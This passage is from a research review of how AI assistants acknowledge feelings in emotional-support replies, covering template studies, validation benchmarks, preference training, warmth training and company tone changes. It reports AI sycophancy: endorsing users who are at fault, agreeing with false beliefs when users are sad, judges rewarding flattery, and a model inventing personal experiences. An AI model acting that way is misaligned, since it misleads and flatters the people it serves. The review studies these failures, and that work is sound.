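The researchers described the usual order with a regular expression, a notation programmers use to search for patterns in text. Their template begins with `X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`. Square brackets mean "any of these letters", a plus sign means "one or more", and a question mark means "one or none".

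Suppose the assistant writes to Ruth: "I'm so sorry. You put two weeks into those figures and then watched Martin present them without your name. Anyone would be angry. You can handle this. Write to Martin today and apologise for the wording. Recalling the email won't work now that people have read it." Written as a string, this reply is XPVEAI, and all of it fits the pattern.

| Part | What it allows | In the reply to Ruth |
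|---|---|---|
| `X?` | One emotional expression, or none | "I'm so sorry." |
| `[PV]+` | Paraphrasing and validation, in any order and as often as the writer likes | "You put two weeks into those figures…" and "Anyone would be angry." |
| `[XE]?` | One emotional expression or one piece of encouragement, or neither | "You can handle this." |
| `[AIP]+` | Advice, information and more paraphrasing, in any order | "Write to Martin today…" and "Recalling the email won't work…" |

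A reply that goes straight to the advice doesn't fit the pattern. Neither does one that validates Ruth's anger, asks whether she saw all of Martin's slides, and then advises her, because the pattern doesn't include such a question.

A reply can fit the pattern without giving advice, because paraphrasing can fill the last part as well as the second. For example, "Anyone would be angry. You put two weeks into those figures" fits as VP. In the larger study, 88% of Llama 3.3's replies fitted the pattern but only 55% contained advice, so at least 33% fitted without any. A match is therefore good evidence that a reply opens with an acknowledgment, but not that it goes on to give advice.

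### How often replies fit

After this opening, the fuller template returns to validation, encouragement, emotional expression or reappraisal, then to advice, information or paraphrasing, and repeats these two steps once. A shorter reply also fits the template if it ends after completing an earlier stage. For replies that fit, the last column shows the share of their tactics that the fuller template covers.

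| Writer | Opening fits | Fuller template fits | Share of the reply covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Smaller study** | | | |
| People with psychology training | 61% | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| **Larger study** | | | |
| Reddit commenters | 12% | 6% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 88% | 83% | 91% |
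| Qwen3 | 62% | 60% | 81% |

The gap between AI and people is wide in both studies, but the Reddit figures exaggerate it. 68% of the Reddit comments included something about the commenter's own life, which the template doesn't cover. The AI models in the smaller study never did this, presumably because they have no personal life to mention. The template also describes how AI models write, so it could miss habits that people have. A fairer test of variety would find the pattern that best fits human replies and count how many replies follow it.

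The percentages are also approximate, because the tactics are hard to label. When human coders independently labelled the same replies, it took an average of 3.7 changes to turn one coder's string into another's, in strings of about 10.6 letters. The AI labeller matched the human coders' labels only moderately well, and validation was among its weaker categories.

The instructions may have made the AI replies more alike. The models were told to write 100 to 150 words, while people had no limit, and a short reply leaves less room for an unusual structure. But GPT-4 Turbo's replies averaged 234 words, the same as the human ones, and 88% of them still fitted the opening pattern. The instruction to act as a "peer supporter" and be empathic may matter more. These results don't show how an assistant would begin if Ruth only asked it to check the spelling of her apology.

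All six models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the analysis on models from late 2026. The newer model in each pair fitted the template less often, and Qwen's match with the opening pattern fell from 91% to 62%. That could mean the habit is weakening, but the posts and the labeller also changed.

### Readers like these replies

In the smaller study, 500 other people rated the replies for empathy without knowing who had written them. The human replies averaged 3.71 out of 5, and the three models' replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20, a small-to-medium difference (*d* = 0.37 to 0.45). Length doesn't explain the difference, because Llama's replies were much shorter than the human ones and still scored higher.

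Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the models do well because they have learned a well-liked template. That is plausible, but the averages can't establish it, since AI replies also differ from human ones in many other ways, such as polish. Comparing human replies that fit the template with human replies that don't would be a better test.

Each person in that experiment also read only four to eight replies, each to a different post. The researchers say people may not notice the predictable rhythm the first few times they encounter it. Someone who consults an assistant every evening would encounter it far more often than these readers did.

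### How much more do AI models validate than people do?

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, or standard test, that grew out of the research on social sycophancy described earlier. It measures validation in replies to ordinary requests for advice. GPT-4o judges whether each reply validates the user's emotions or point of view. In a sample that people also labelled, its judgments matched theirs at least 83% of the time.

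Across 3,027 requests, 11 models validated the user in 72% of replies on average, compared with 22% for people. In one example, a married woman with a baby asks how to be more confident when making friends. A person suggests a group for mothers and babies, and says she'll at least have motherhood in common with the others. DeepSeek begins its reply, "First of all, I want to validate what you're feeling".

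When other forum users had judged a post's writer to be in the wrong, the models on average still validated the writer more often than people did, by the same 50 percentage points. But Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash validated those writers no more often than people did, so a high rate isn't inevitable. The human rate isn't necessarily right either, since online commenters can be curt and some of the people asking for advice might have welcomed a kind word.

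The researchers also had GPT-4o retell 1,591 conflicts from the other person's side. On average, the models validated both sides in 60% of cases. This can be consistent, because Ruth and Martin could both be hurt and both deserve some sympathy. When the models had to give a one-word verdict, in 48% of cases they told each side that they weren't in the wrong, which is harder to defend.

The validation score is a poor measure of whether a reply endorses someone's conduct. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked at warm replies that also told the writer what they had done wrong. For Qwen models, ELEPHANT's measure counted 73% to 92% of these replies as validating. It would probably also count "Your anger is understandable. Calling him a thief in front of the team was unfair." The 50-point gap is good evidence that AI models are warmer than human commenters,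 but not that they are 50 points more likely to take the user's side.

### Tests of newer models

More recent audits suggest that excessive validation is still common and varies greatly between models. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested ten models on work and personal conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 over-validated least, and GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 over-validated most. Many of the models validated more in personal conflicts than in work ones. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) applied part of ELEPHANT to Claude Haiku 4.5 and found validation in 80% of its replies, compared with 30% of people's. However, it used only ten questions.

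*FIGS* (2026) includes models from late 2026 and scores sycophancy separately from well-judged validation. Without special instructions, about 49% of Claude Fable 5.1's test conversations and 64% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's showed at least some sycophancy. Most of these failures were not severe. 31 of Claude's 386 conversations and 81 of Gemini's 390 received the worst score, compared with 12 of GPT-6-Astra's.

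*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests for a broader range of undesirable behaviour, found signs of improvement. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the rate was 40% for GPT-4o and 20% for GPT-6-Astra. But the choice of judge makes a large difference. The rate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 29% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and 41% with GPT-5.4.

Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, repeated ELEPHANT's test of conflicts told from both sides with DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before it answers, and found it less likely to side with whoever was asking. Klem and Peters ran the same 1,000 posts through the ordinary chat interface and through the API that software developers use, and found that social sycophancy differed between the two. Researchers usually test models through the API, so their results may not match what Ruth would see on her phone. None of these audits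 recorded the order of tactics, so they can't show whether assistants still follow the template.

### From a slight preference to a habit

The models probably learned the parts of the template from human writing. In the smaller template study, people and AI models used the same tactics most often (correlations between 0.94 and 0.98), and 61% of the replies from people with psychology training fitted the opening pattern. But the models follow the template much more consistently. Preference training could explain that, but confirming it would require comparing the same model's replies before and after such training, which nobody appears to have done with the template.

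Cheng and colleagues found direct evidence that the training data favour validation. They examined pairs of replies to 1,445 requests for advice, taken from three collections of human or automated preferences. Of the preferred replies, 38% were validating, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. In 10,000 pairs from another collection, which developers use to make models helpful and harmless, the figures were 5% and 4%. Both differences were statistically significant but small. If validation in one reply is unrelated to validation in the other, a gap of 38% to 33% means that the validating reply was preferred in about 55% of the pairs in which only one validated. It may sometimes have been preferred for other reasons, such as better advice.

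A preference this slight could still produce a strong habit. Developers commonly train a reward model to predict which reply a judge would prefer, then adjust the assistant to score well with it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formula for converting scores into probabilities. If one reply scores *d* points more than another, the probability that a judge prefers it is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)). A 55% preference therefore corresponds to an advantage of about 0.2 points.

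Developers usually also penalise the assistant for departing too far from how it wrote before. If training finds the best trade-off between the score and this penalty, weighted by β, it multiplies the odds of a validating opening by *e*^(0.2/β). Suppose the assistant initially validates in half of its replies.

| Weight of the penalty (β) | Odds multiplied by | Validating replies after training |
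|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% |

This idealised calculation assumes that the replies are otherwise equally good and that the reward model has learned the judges' preference exactly. But it shows how an assistant can use a validating opening in nearly every reply even if nobody wants one every time. The opening earns the same small bonus in each reply, and when the penalty is light, the assistant gains little by leaving it out.

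### Why judges wouldn't notice the repetition

*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is an example of how researchers collect judges' preferences about emotional support. The researchers took real conversations between people and AI models, stopped them partway, and had three models each write the next reply. Annotators saw one anonymous pair of replies at a time, in random order, and the majority of three annotators decided which was better. This produced about 2,800 pairs.

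The procedure is sensible and fair to both replies, but it doesn't show annotators whether a model repeats a phrase across conversations. An annotator who prefers "Your feelings are completely valid" in Ruth's conversation doesn't know that the same model told six other people the same thing that morning. Someone who reads the earlier turns might notice repetition, but only within that conversation.

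Annotators may often have no reply without validation to choose. If two models each validate in 90% of their replies, independently of each other, both replies will validate in 81% of pairs. Even if annotators are tired of the formula, their choice in these pairs doesn't show the developer whether people would prefer replies without it. This follows from how the comparisons work, but no experiment has tested whether annotators would choose differently after seeing many replies from the same model.

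A stock opening is also easy to write and safe. A careful annotator may mark down a specific acknowledgment for assuming something the assistant can't know, but no one can show that Ruth's feelings aren't valid. This is a reasonable guess about why stock phrases do well, but nobody has compared stock and specific acknowledgments in preference data.

### Flattery and vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues came closest to such a comparison. They had an AI model rewrite replies so that the versions differed mainly in one feature, such as length, flattery or vagueness. They then compared which versions people chose with which ones four reward models and three AI judges chose. To test flattery, they used questions that already express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"

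People chose the more flattering reply about half the time, so on average they showed no preference for or against flattery. The AI judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. The reward models, trained on existing preference data, chose it about as often as people did or slightly less. Developers who use a chatbot to judge replies may therefore reward flattery much more than those who use such a reward model.

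Using a different chatbot as the judge might not help. *From Measurement to Expertise* (2025) compared several AI models as judges of empathy and found that they applied nearly the same concept of it, despite differences in training. They also captured empathy in general better than its separate dimensions. If one such judge scores a validating opening highly, others probably will too.

Both reward models and AI judges favored vague replies much more than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that models may learn this preference because vague statements are harder to prove wrong, which fits the idea that a stock acknowledgment is safe. But their vague replies answered technical questions about language processing, and their flattering ones praised or agreed with the user. Neither experiment tested replies that sympathized with a user's feelings, so both support the explanation only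 by analogy.

### When some users want validation and others don't

Even a better-designed reward might teach an assistant one habit that it uses with everyone. Zhang and colleagues showed this for endorsement, using a training system in which an AI model plays the user. Each simulated user has a private goal, and the assistant is rewarded according to how the user feels at the end. In the original system, about a quarter of the users want to hear that they did nothing wrong, but the assistant can't see which ones.

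The researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, varying only the share of validation-seeking users in training, from none to half. They then tested the copies on 1,000 forum posts, half by people whom other forum users had judged to be at fault. Each 10-percentage-point increase in validation-seeking users made the model 3 to 4 points more likely to endorse people at fault. With no such users in training, the model endorsed people at fault at close to the original rate of 34%.

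The model had become more likely to endorse people, whether or not they were at fault or had asked for honesty. It had not become worse at identifying who was at fault. Among those at fault, endorsement rose by 13 points when they didn't ask for honesty and by 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong. Adding "Please be honest with me" would hardly have protected Ruth from an assistant trained this way.

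When the assistant could see users' goals during training, it mostly endorsed those who wanted endorsement, so the habit of endorsing users in general seems to come from not knowing what each one wants. Stock acknowledgment could develop the same way if some people like it and others barely mind it, because an assistant that can't tell them apart will do best by acknowledging everyone. The experiment doesn't confirm this, since the copies' scores on ELEPHANT's validation measure didn't rise. But this model already validated people at fault far more often than human commenters do, so its scores may have had little room to rise.

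### What happens when developers train for warmth

Assistants may also sound sympathetic because their developers want them to. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, note that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and that Anthropic aims for a "warm relationship" with users. Their experiment tested how training for warmth affects accuracy.

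Researchers took real conversations with chatbots and had the chatbots' replies rewritten to be warmer, with more empathy and validation but the same intended content. They then trained five models to imitate the warmer replies. The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The average increase was 7.4 percentage points, although the article's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points.

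The gap grew to 11 points when users stated a mistaken belief with their question, and to 11.9 points when they said they were sad. In one example, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes and then agrees. Anger did not significantly widen the gap. Ruth is angry but also mistaken about the slides, so a warm model might be more inclined than the original to accept that Martin left her name out.

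To check whether any retraining would have done some damage, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals, and one did better, which suggests that the warmth caused the damage. All the warm models except the smallest did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could easily have missed the problem.

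The training added sympathy, validation, informality and friendliness all at once, so it can't show that acknowledging a feeling by itself makes a model less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues think that warmth and reluctance to contradict people occur together in the human writing that models learn from. If they are right, the problem is what usually follows "Anyone would be angry", not the sentence itself. An assistant could in principle learn to write that sentence and then correct Ruth, as in an empathetic refutation.

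### A predictable form can say something specific

Formulaic acknowledgments aren't necessarily empty. Gueorguieva and colleagues reject a comparison with an automated voicemail message because the models often refer back to what the person said. Paraphrasing, which appeared in at least 95% of the AI replies in both studies, is the tactic most likely to contain a specific detail.

These two replies have the same string, PVA:

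- "It sounds like you're going through a lot at work. Your feelings are valid. Try talking to your colleague."
- "You still have to face a team that has read your email. Anyone would dread that. Write to Martin before you go in."

A study of tactics can't distinguish the first, which would suit millions of people, from the second, which would suit few besides Ruth. So a reply that fits the template isn't necessarily a stock reply. People use fixed forms too. Most people begin a condolence letter by saying how sorry they are, but the letter can still be full of memories of the person who died.

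A fixed order has a drawback even when the details are right. The researchers point out that a model that responds the same way to every kind of situation must be ignoring some features of the situation. If Ruth says she has calmed down and only wants help with the second sentence of her apology, even a well-observed paragraph about her anger delays that help.

Researchers could measure how many AI acknowledgments are formulaic by showing readers only the opening of each reply and asking which of several messages it answered. If readers did no better than chance, the opening would be formulaic, however sympathetic it sounded. None of the studies described here did this, so there is good evidence about how regularly AI models acknowledge feelings but little about how often they say anything specific to the person.

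## How do users react to stock acknowledgments, and what has been tried instead?

People tend to like the formula when they judge a single AI reply, but can find it hollow when they talk to the same model for most of an hour. Researchers and companies have tried banning phrases, having models rewrite their replies, and rewarding models for varying their tactics. Some of the resulting replies sound more natural or score higher for empathy. None of the tests described here measured whether people became more willing to accept that they were wrong.

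### Forty-five minutes with one chatbot

Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *MATE*, asked 29 Koreans aged 19 to 28 to get to know OpenAI's GPT-4o in a text chat. Each participant and GPT-4o answered 33 questions from an exercise that makes strangers feel close. An early question asks whom you would most like as a dinner guest, and the last asks you to share a personal problem and get the other person's advice. GPT-4o played a character whose personality and values matched the participant's, were the opposite, or were average. Participants rated how close they felt to GPT-4o after every 11 questions, or about 15 minutes, and the researchers interviewed them at the end.

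Many participants said the model validated whatever they told it without responding to the details, and that it sounded formal and repetitive. One accused it of "just picking keywords from what I said" and noticed that it ended nearly every reply by asking whether to move on to the next question.

In one exchange, a participant described becoming depressed at home during the pandemic and then having a difficult time during a break from university. The model replied that the participant had had "quite a range of experiences" and seemed to have been through a lot. It said it was glad they were now enjoying their club activities, and suggested moving on. This wasn't purely a stock reply, since the participant had mentioned the clubs, but it picked out the cheerful detail and passed over the depression.

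Hong and colleagues argue that this failure shows only over several turns, because any one of these replies contains the usual signs of empathy. That is plausible, but they interviewed people only at the end, so they can't say how many replies it took for the failure to show. In their second study, an automatic measure of empathy scored conversations that people had found hollow or excessive almost the same as those they had found well judged (0.30 and 0.31). With only 29 conversations, the study could have missed anything short of a large difference.

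Despite their complaints, people felt closer to the model after each stage. They also tended to feel closer when it used fewer set phrases for changing the subject (*r* = −0.39). That correlation is weak evidence about acknowledgments, because the measure included phrases such as "Shall we move on to the next question?" but not phrases such as "Your feelings are valid." Closeness also rose steadily as people revealed more about themselves, so any phrase that became rarer during the conversation could have shown a similar correlation.

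### A friendlier tone and more agreement

In the second study, with 53 new participants, GPT-4o reviewed and rewrote each reply before the participant saw it. Hong and colleagues instructed it to write casually, to stop asking for its partner's opinion, and to offer advice or empathy only when the partner's concern fitted its own character. They wanted the model to sound less formulaic and to stop agreeing indiscriminately.

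The first part worked. The scores for wording in the table come from counts of Korean keywords.

| | Original replies | Rewritten replies |
|---|---|---|
| Casual wording | 0.24 | 1.09 |
| Formal wording | 1.32 | 0.00 |
| Agreement | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Closeness after the first stage (1 to 7) | 2.26 | 2.87 |
| People with a matching character who found it too positive or agreeable | 1 of 13 | 10 of 16 |

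Some participants were surprised by how human the model seemed, but others found it insincere, and one called it "almost too inhumanly positive". The model sounded less scripted, but it also agreed more, even though one of the instructions was meant to prevent that.

The researchers suggest that a matching character shared more of the participant's concerns and so had more occasions to offer empathy. Agreement rose by 98% with matching characters and by 25% with reversed ones, but the matching characters had started lower, and both kinds ended at the same score, 0.20. The amount of agreement therefore can't by itself explain why people with a matching character complained so much.

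The count also mixes acknowledgment with agreement, because it includes the Korean for "I understand" and "me too" alongside "I agree". Several keywords are casual forms, so rewriting a formal reply in a casual style could have raised the count without making the model more agreeable. But two people who read a sample of the replies also found agreement more often in the rewritten ones (70% against 44%), though their judgments of what counted as agreement matched only moderately.

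The rewritten replies gave the model an early advantage in closeness (*d* = 0.53). By the end of the conversation, the difference was smaller (*d* = 0.22) and no longer significant. If the researchers had stopped after 15 minutes, they would have concluded that the rewriting worked. But the two estimates are too imprecise to prove that the advantage faded. The researchers also recruited the two groups separately and changed several instructions at once.

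The model had no instruction to use details from what the person had said. Rewriting "Your feelings are completely valid" as "Yeah, anyone would be furious" might make Ruth feel she was talking to a person, but it would show no more knowledge of her situation. The study also measured closeness between partners who had nothing to argue about, so we can't tell from it how she would take the advice that followed.

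### Knowing that the words come from an AI

Better wording can't change the fact that an assistant is an AI. Yin, Jia and Wakslak tested how much this matters in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024). People who described a situation in their own lives felt more heard by AI-written replies than by human-written ones. But they felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI, whether or not it did.

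*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports the same penalty across nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI wrote the replies, but people rated those labelled as human more empathic and supportive. They gave lower ratings to a supposedly human reply if they suspected that its writer had used AI.

The penalty came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. So "I'm so sorry, my heart goes out to you" probably loses more from the label than "Did you see all of his slides?", which is useful to Ruth even if nobody cares about the answer. Stock phrases may even act as a label themselves. If people come to associate "Your feelings are completely valid" with chatbots, they could find it less convincing from a sincere friend too, though these studies did not test particular phrases.

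People who feel less heard aren't necessarily harder to correct. In the labelling experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted advice more when it was labelled as human, but it didn't influence them noticeably more. An assistant that seemed more human might therefore get better ratings without making Ruth any more likely to apologize.

### Repeating the same tactics

After finding the template in single replies, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for repetition across whole conversations. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) uses "stickiness" as its main measure, the probability that a tactic from one reply appears again in the next. Suppose an assistant validates Ruth's anger and gives advice, then validates her anger again and asks a question. One of the two earlier tactics has reappeared, so the stickiness is 0.5.

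Stickiness was between 0.50 and 0.56 in 322 real conversations where people sought emotional support from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2, compared with 0.27 in 50 conversations with human supporters. The models gave advice in 64% to 89% of their replies and asked questions in 25% to 34%, while human supporters asked questions in 42%. The models and human supporters scored almost the same on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, presumably because a model can do the same thing in every reply while the subject changes.

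Length may explain part of the gap. The human supporters averaged only 21 words and about two of the ten tactics per reply. If tactics were equally common and chosen at random, a reply with two would repeat any given earlier tactic 20% of the time, and a reply with five would do so 50% of the time. But the researchers also checked how often a tactic appeared when the previous reply had not used it. Having just used a tactic made little difference to whether people used it again but a large difference for the models, so the models do seem to get stuck on the same tactics.

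There is slight evidence that users mind repetitive replies. In 69 of the conversations, people rated the AI afterwards, and those who got more repetitive replies were less willing to use it again (rank correlation of −0.29). But this was the only significant result among eight correlations, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Rewarding a change of tactic

Zhan and colleagues' remedy is a training method called MINT, which rewards a model for departing from the tactics of the previous reply. At each step the model writes eight candidate replies to the same message. A second model labels the tactics in every sentence, and a program measures the candidate's novelty with this formula:

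novelty = Σ *Q*(*k*) × ln(*Q*(*k*) / *P*(*k*))

Here *Q*(*k*) is tactic *k*'s share of the tactics in the new reply, *P*(*k*) is its share in the previous one, and the sum covers all ten tactics. Two replies with the same mix of tactics have a novelty of 0. The program adds 0.1 to every tactic's count to avoid dividing by zero, and it caps novelty at 5.

Rewarding novelty alone would favor nonsense, so a third model scores each candidate's quality. Its developers had trained it on more than 36,000 comparisons between counselling replies. The program rescales the novelty and quality scores so that the lowest of the eight candidates on each gets 0 and the highest gets 1, then adds the two. It reduces the total for replies longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). Training then makes the candidates with above-average totals more likely and the others less likely.

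Suppose the assistant's last reply to Ruth had one sentence of validation and one of advice. The table compares three possible next replies, with invented quality scores.

| Candidate | Novelty | Novelty, rescaled | Quality, rescaled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Anyone would be angry. Write to Martin today." | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "Anyone would be angry. Did you see all of his slides?" | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
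| "You left before he finished. Did you see all of his slides?" | 1.60 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The second candidate wins because it changes one tactic without losing much quality. If the assistant then asked a question in every reply, questions would stop counting as new, and something else would earn more reward.

Zhan and colleagues tested MINT on two small versions of Qwen3, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The table shows results for the larger one. An AI judge scored empathy on six criteria, and its scores agreed with those of human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

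| Method | Empathy (1 to 5) | Stickiness | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 2.90 | 0.27 | 21 |
| Prompt to be empathic | 3.75 | 0.57 | 75 |
| Prompt that also lists the tactics already used | 3.78 | 0.40 | 73 |
| Training for quality only | 4.62 | 0.67 | 205 |
| Training for quality and varied wording | 4.58 | 0.57 | 149 |
| MINT | 4.67 | 0.42 | 170 |

MINT combined the highest empathy score with low stickiness. It used about as many tactics per reply as the model with the basic prompt (4.67 and 4.65), so stickiness fell because it chose different tactics, not because it used fewer. But nearly all the improvement in empathy came from the quality reward, which produced an empathy score of 4.62 without any reward for novelty. Telling the model which tactics it had already seen in the conversation reduced repetition just as much, without any training. On the smaller model,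 stickiness stayed at 0.51 with MINT.

Rewarding variety within a single reply backfired. The 4-billion-parameter model used almost nine of the ten tactics in each reply, and its score for shifting attention to itself rose from 1.08 to 4.23 out of 5. Self-disclosure counts as a tactic, so the model was presumably rewarded for describing experiences it had never had.

The test has two important limits. Each reply continued a conversation in which a person had written all the earlier supportive messages, so the models never had to avoid repeating themselves. The AI judge's criteria also favour validation and questions and penalise unsolicited advice. Those criteria suit someone who wants to talk, but Ruth has asked what to do, and sympathetic questions alone could leave her without an answer.

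New tactics don't guarantee new wording either. In one of the researchers' examples, someone is exhausted by a promotion and worried about neglecting their family. The article prints replies from both model sizes with the basic prompt, with quality training and with MINT, and all six include "You're not alone in this".

### What OpenAI changed

Companies have mostly worked on phrases that annoyed people. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record several changes in 2026 to "Instant", the version of ChatGPT's model that answers without reasoning at length.

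| Date in 2026 | Model | Stated change | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, better at adapting its tone | ChatGPT |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More "measured and grounded" | ChatGPT and the API |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and "overly declarative" phrases | ChatGPT and the API |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" | Not stated |
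| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in everyday conversation | ChatGPT and the API |

The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the February update "not a huge change". The March release dealt more directly with unwanted soothing. In the announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI admits that the previous model could seem "cringe" and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions, and says the new one uses fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." According to 9to5Mac, such formulaic replies had become a source of memes.

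OpenAI illustrates the change with someone who asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. The old model begins by telling them that they're not broken and that it's not just them. OpenAI calls this statement unhelpful and says the new model goes straight into the answer. But the new reply drops only the wording and still opens with reassurance, saying that many people struggle with dating there, including smart and attractive ones, usually not because anything is wrong with them. It adds "Not a personal failure" near the end.

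The announcement gives percentages for the reduction in factual errors but none for tone, so readers can't tell how much less often the model soothes people. Users who dislike sympathy can also lower the model's warmth in their settings, but that doesn't control whether the remaining sympathy is specific.

Companies have reasons to make such changes cautiously. Some users presumably like being told that they're not broken. When GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default in May, with fewer gratuitous emoji, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted that even subtle changes to a chatbot's tone can provoke a backlash.

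In October 2025, OpenAI also updated its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, with guidance on acknowledging feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or harmful ideas. The guidance concerns people who show signs of delusions or mania. The same distinction would help with Ruth's mistaken belief about the slides, but the release notes don't extend it to ordinary quarrels.

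### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic publishes much of its system prompt, the instructions that its model Claude receives before a conversation. In the version for 5 August 2025, on the page *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4* (2025), Anthropic forbids Claude to start a reply by calling a question, idea or observation good, great, fascinating or anything similar, and asks it to point out flaws in dubious claims instead of validating them.

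The ban on flattery covers praise for what someone has said or asked, but not sympathy for their feelings, so a reply could include "I'm sorry you're dealing with this. Your feelings are completely valid" and still comply. *Evolution of Claude's System Prompts*, an AI-generated comparison that its publisher mostly did not check, reports that Anthropic dropped the ban from its Sonnet models in September 2025 and from its Opus models that November.

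The newer prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, has no such ban in its section on tone. Under that section, Claude should respond to the information people provide, with specific questions and without "relying on generic statements". It should ask no more than one question per reply and try to address even an ambiguous request before seeking clarification. Elsewhere, the prompt warns against reflecting people's feelings back in a way that amplifies distress.

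Claude should also generally avoid quoting or paraphrasing the user's messages, because this can seem rude. This removes a common filler, but it makes a specific acknowledgment harder to write, since a line like "You put two weeks into those figures" is a paraphrase. Claude could instead mention something that follows from Ruth's account, such as that Martin may be dreading the office too. That would show more thought than repeating her words, but Claude would be more likely to get it wrong.

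Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that these instructions apply to Claude's website and mobile apps but not to the API, so a company that builds its own chatbot on Claude doesn't inherit them. They also change often. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) published an AI-written comparison of the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. According to this comparison, the newer prompt drops a rule against thanking people merely for reaching out, another stock opening. Willison also points out that Anthropic leaves parts of the prompt unpublished, and the published parts don't show how often Claude follows them.

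### What each remedy can fix

A model can comply with any of these remedies and still pay no attention to Ruth's situation.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | A reply to Ruth that complies without engaging |
|---|---|---|
| Banning phrases | Wording that people are tired of | "What you're going through makes total sense." |
| Prompting for specifics | Openings that would suit anyone | "Two weeks is a long time to spend on sales figures. Try talking to your colleague." |
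| Asking a question first | Advice that ignores missing facts | "How did that make you feel?" |
| Omitting acknowledgment when the person expressed no feeling | Sympathy that nobody wanted | "Here are five tips for professional emails." |
| Rewarding varied tactics | The same moves in every reply | "You're so strong", after "You're not alone" in the previous reply |

Banning a phrase takes little effort and is easy to check, but a model can always use a synonym. Neither company has published a test of whether its changes reduced stock acknowledgments or whether users took corrections better afterwards.

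Prompting for specifics more directly addresses the main complaint of participants in the Korean study. But those participants also objected to a model that picked out their keywords, so a detail should affect the advice, not just appear in the reply. If the whole team read Ruth's email, the team may need to see the apology too. A reply that mentions the team and then recommends speaking to Martin privately repeats the fact without using it. None of the studies described here compared specific and stock openings before the same criticism.

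Asking a question first has the best evidence, because Feng's students were more willing to follow advice that came after questions. But that advice took their side, so the result may not apply to criticism. Models can learn to ask more. MINT raised the larger model's score for encouraging people to elaborate from 1.64 to 4.86 out of 5. But one of its sample replies contains three questions whose answers seem unlikely to change the advice.

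Leaving out the acknowledgment makes sense when Ruth only wants help with the second sentence of her apology. The decision is harder when people imply a feeling without naming it. "Why can't I find love in San Francisco?" contains no word for a feeling, but few people ask it out of curiosity. The rewriting instructions in the Korean study also made empathy conditional, but on whether the concern suited the model's character, so the results offer little evidence about when to leave out an acknowledgment. A fair test would compare answers with and without an acknowledgment for both kinds of message, and record whether people accepted the advice.

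Rewarding varied tactics has the most developed method and the clearest measurements, but it could make it harder for an assistant to keep disagreeing. Suppose the assistant tells Ruth that her name was on the last slide, and she replies that Martin must have added it afterwards. The assistant may need to correct her again, perhaps by pointing to when he saved the file. Under MINT, a second reply that only gave information would earn no novelty reward, while a switch to encouragement would earn one. The quality reward might outweigh this, but Zhan and colleagues tested only supportive conversations, in which the model did not have to correct the same mistaken belief twice.
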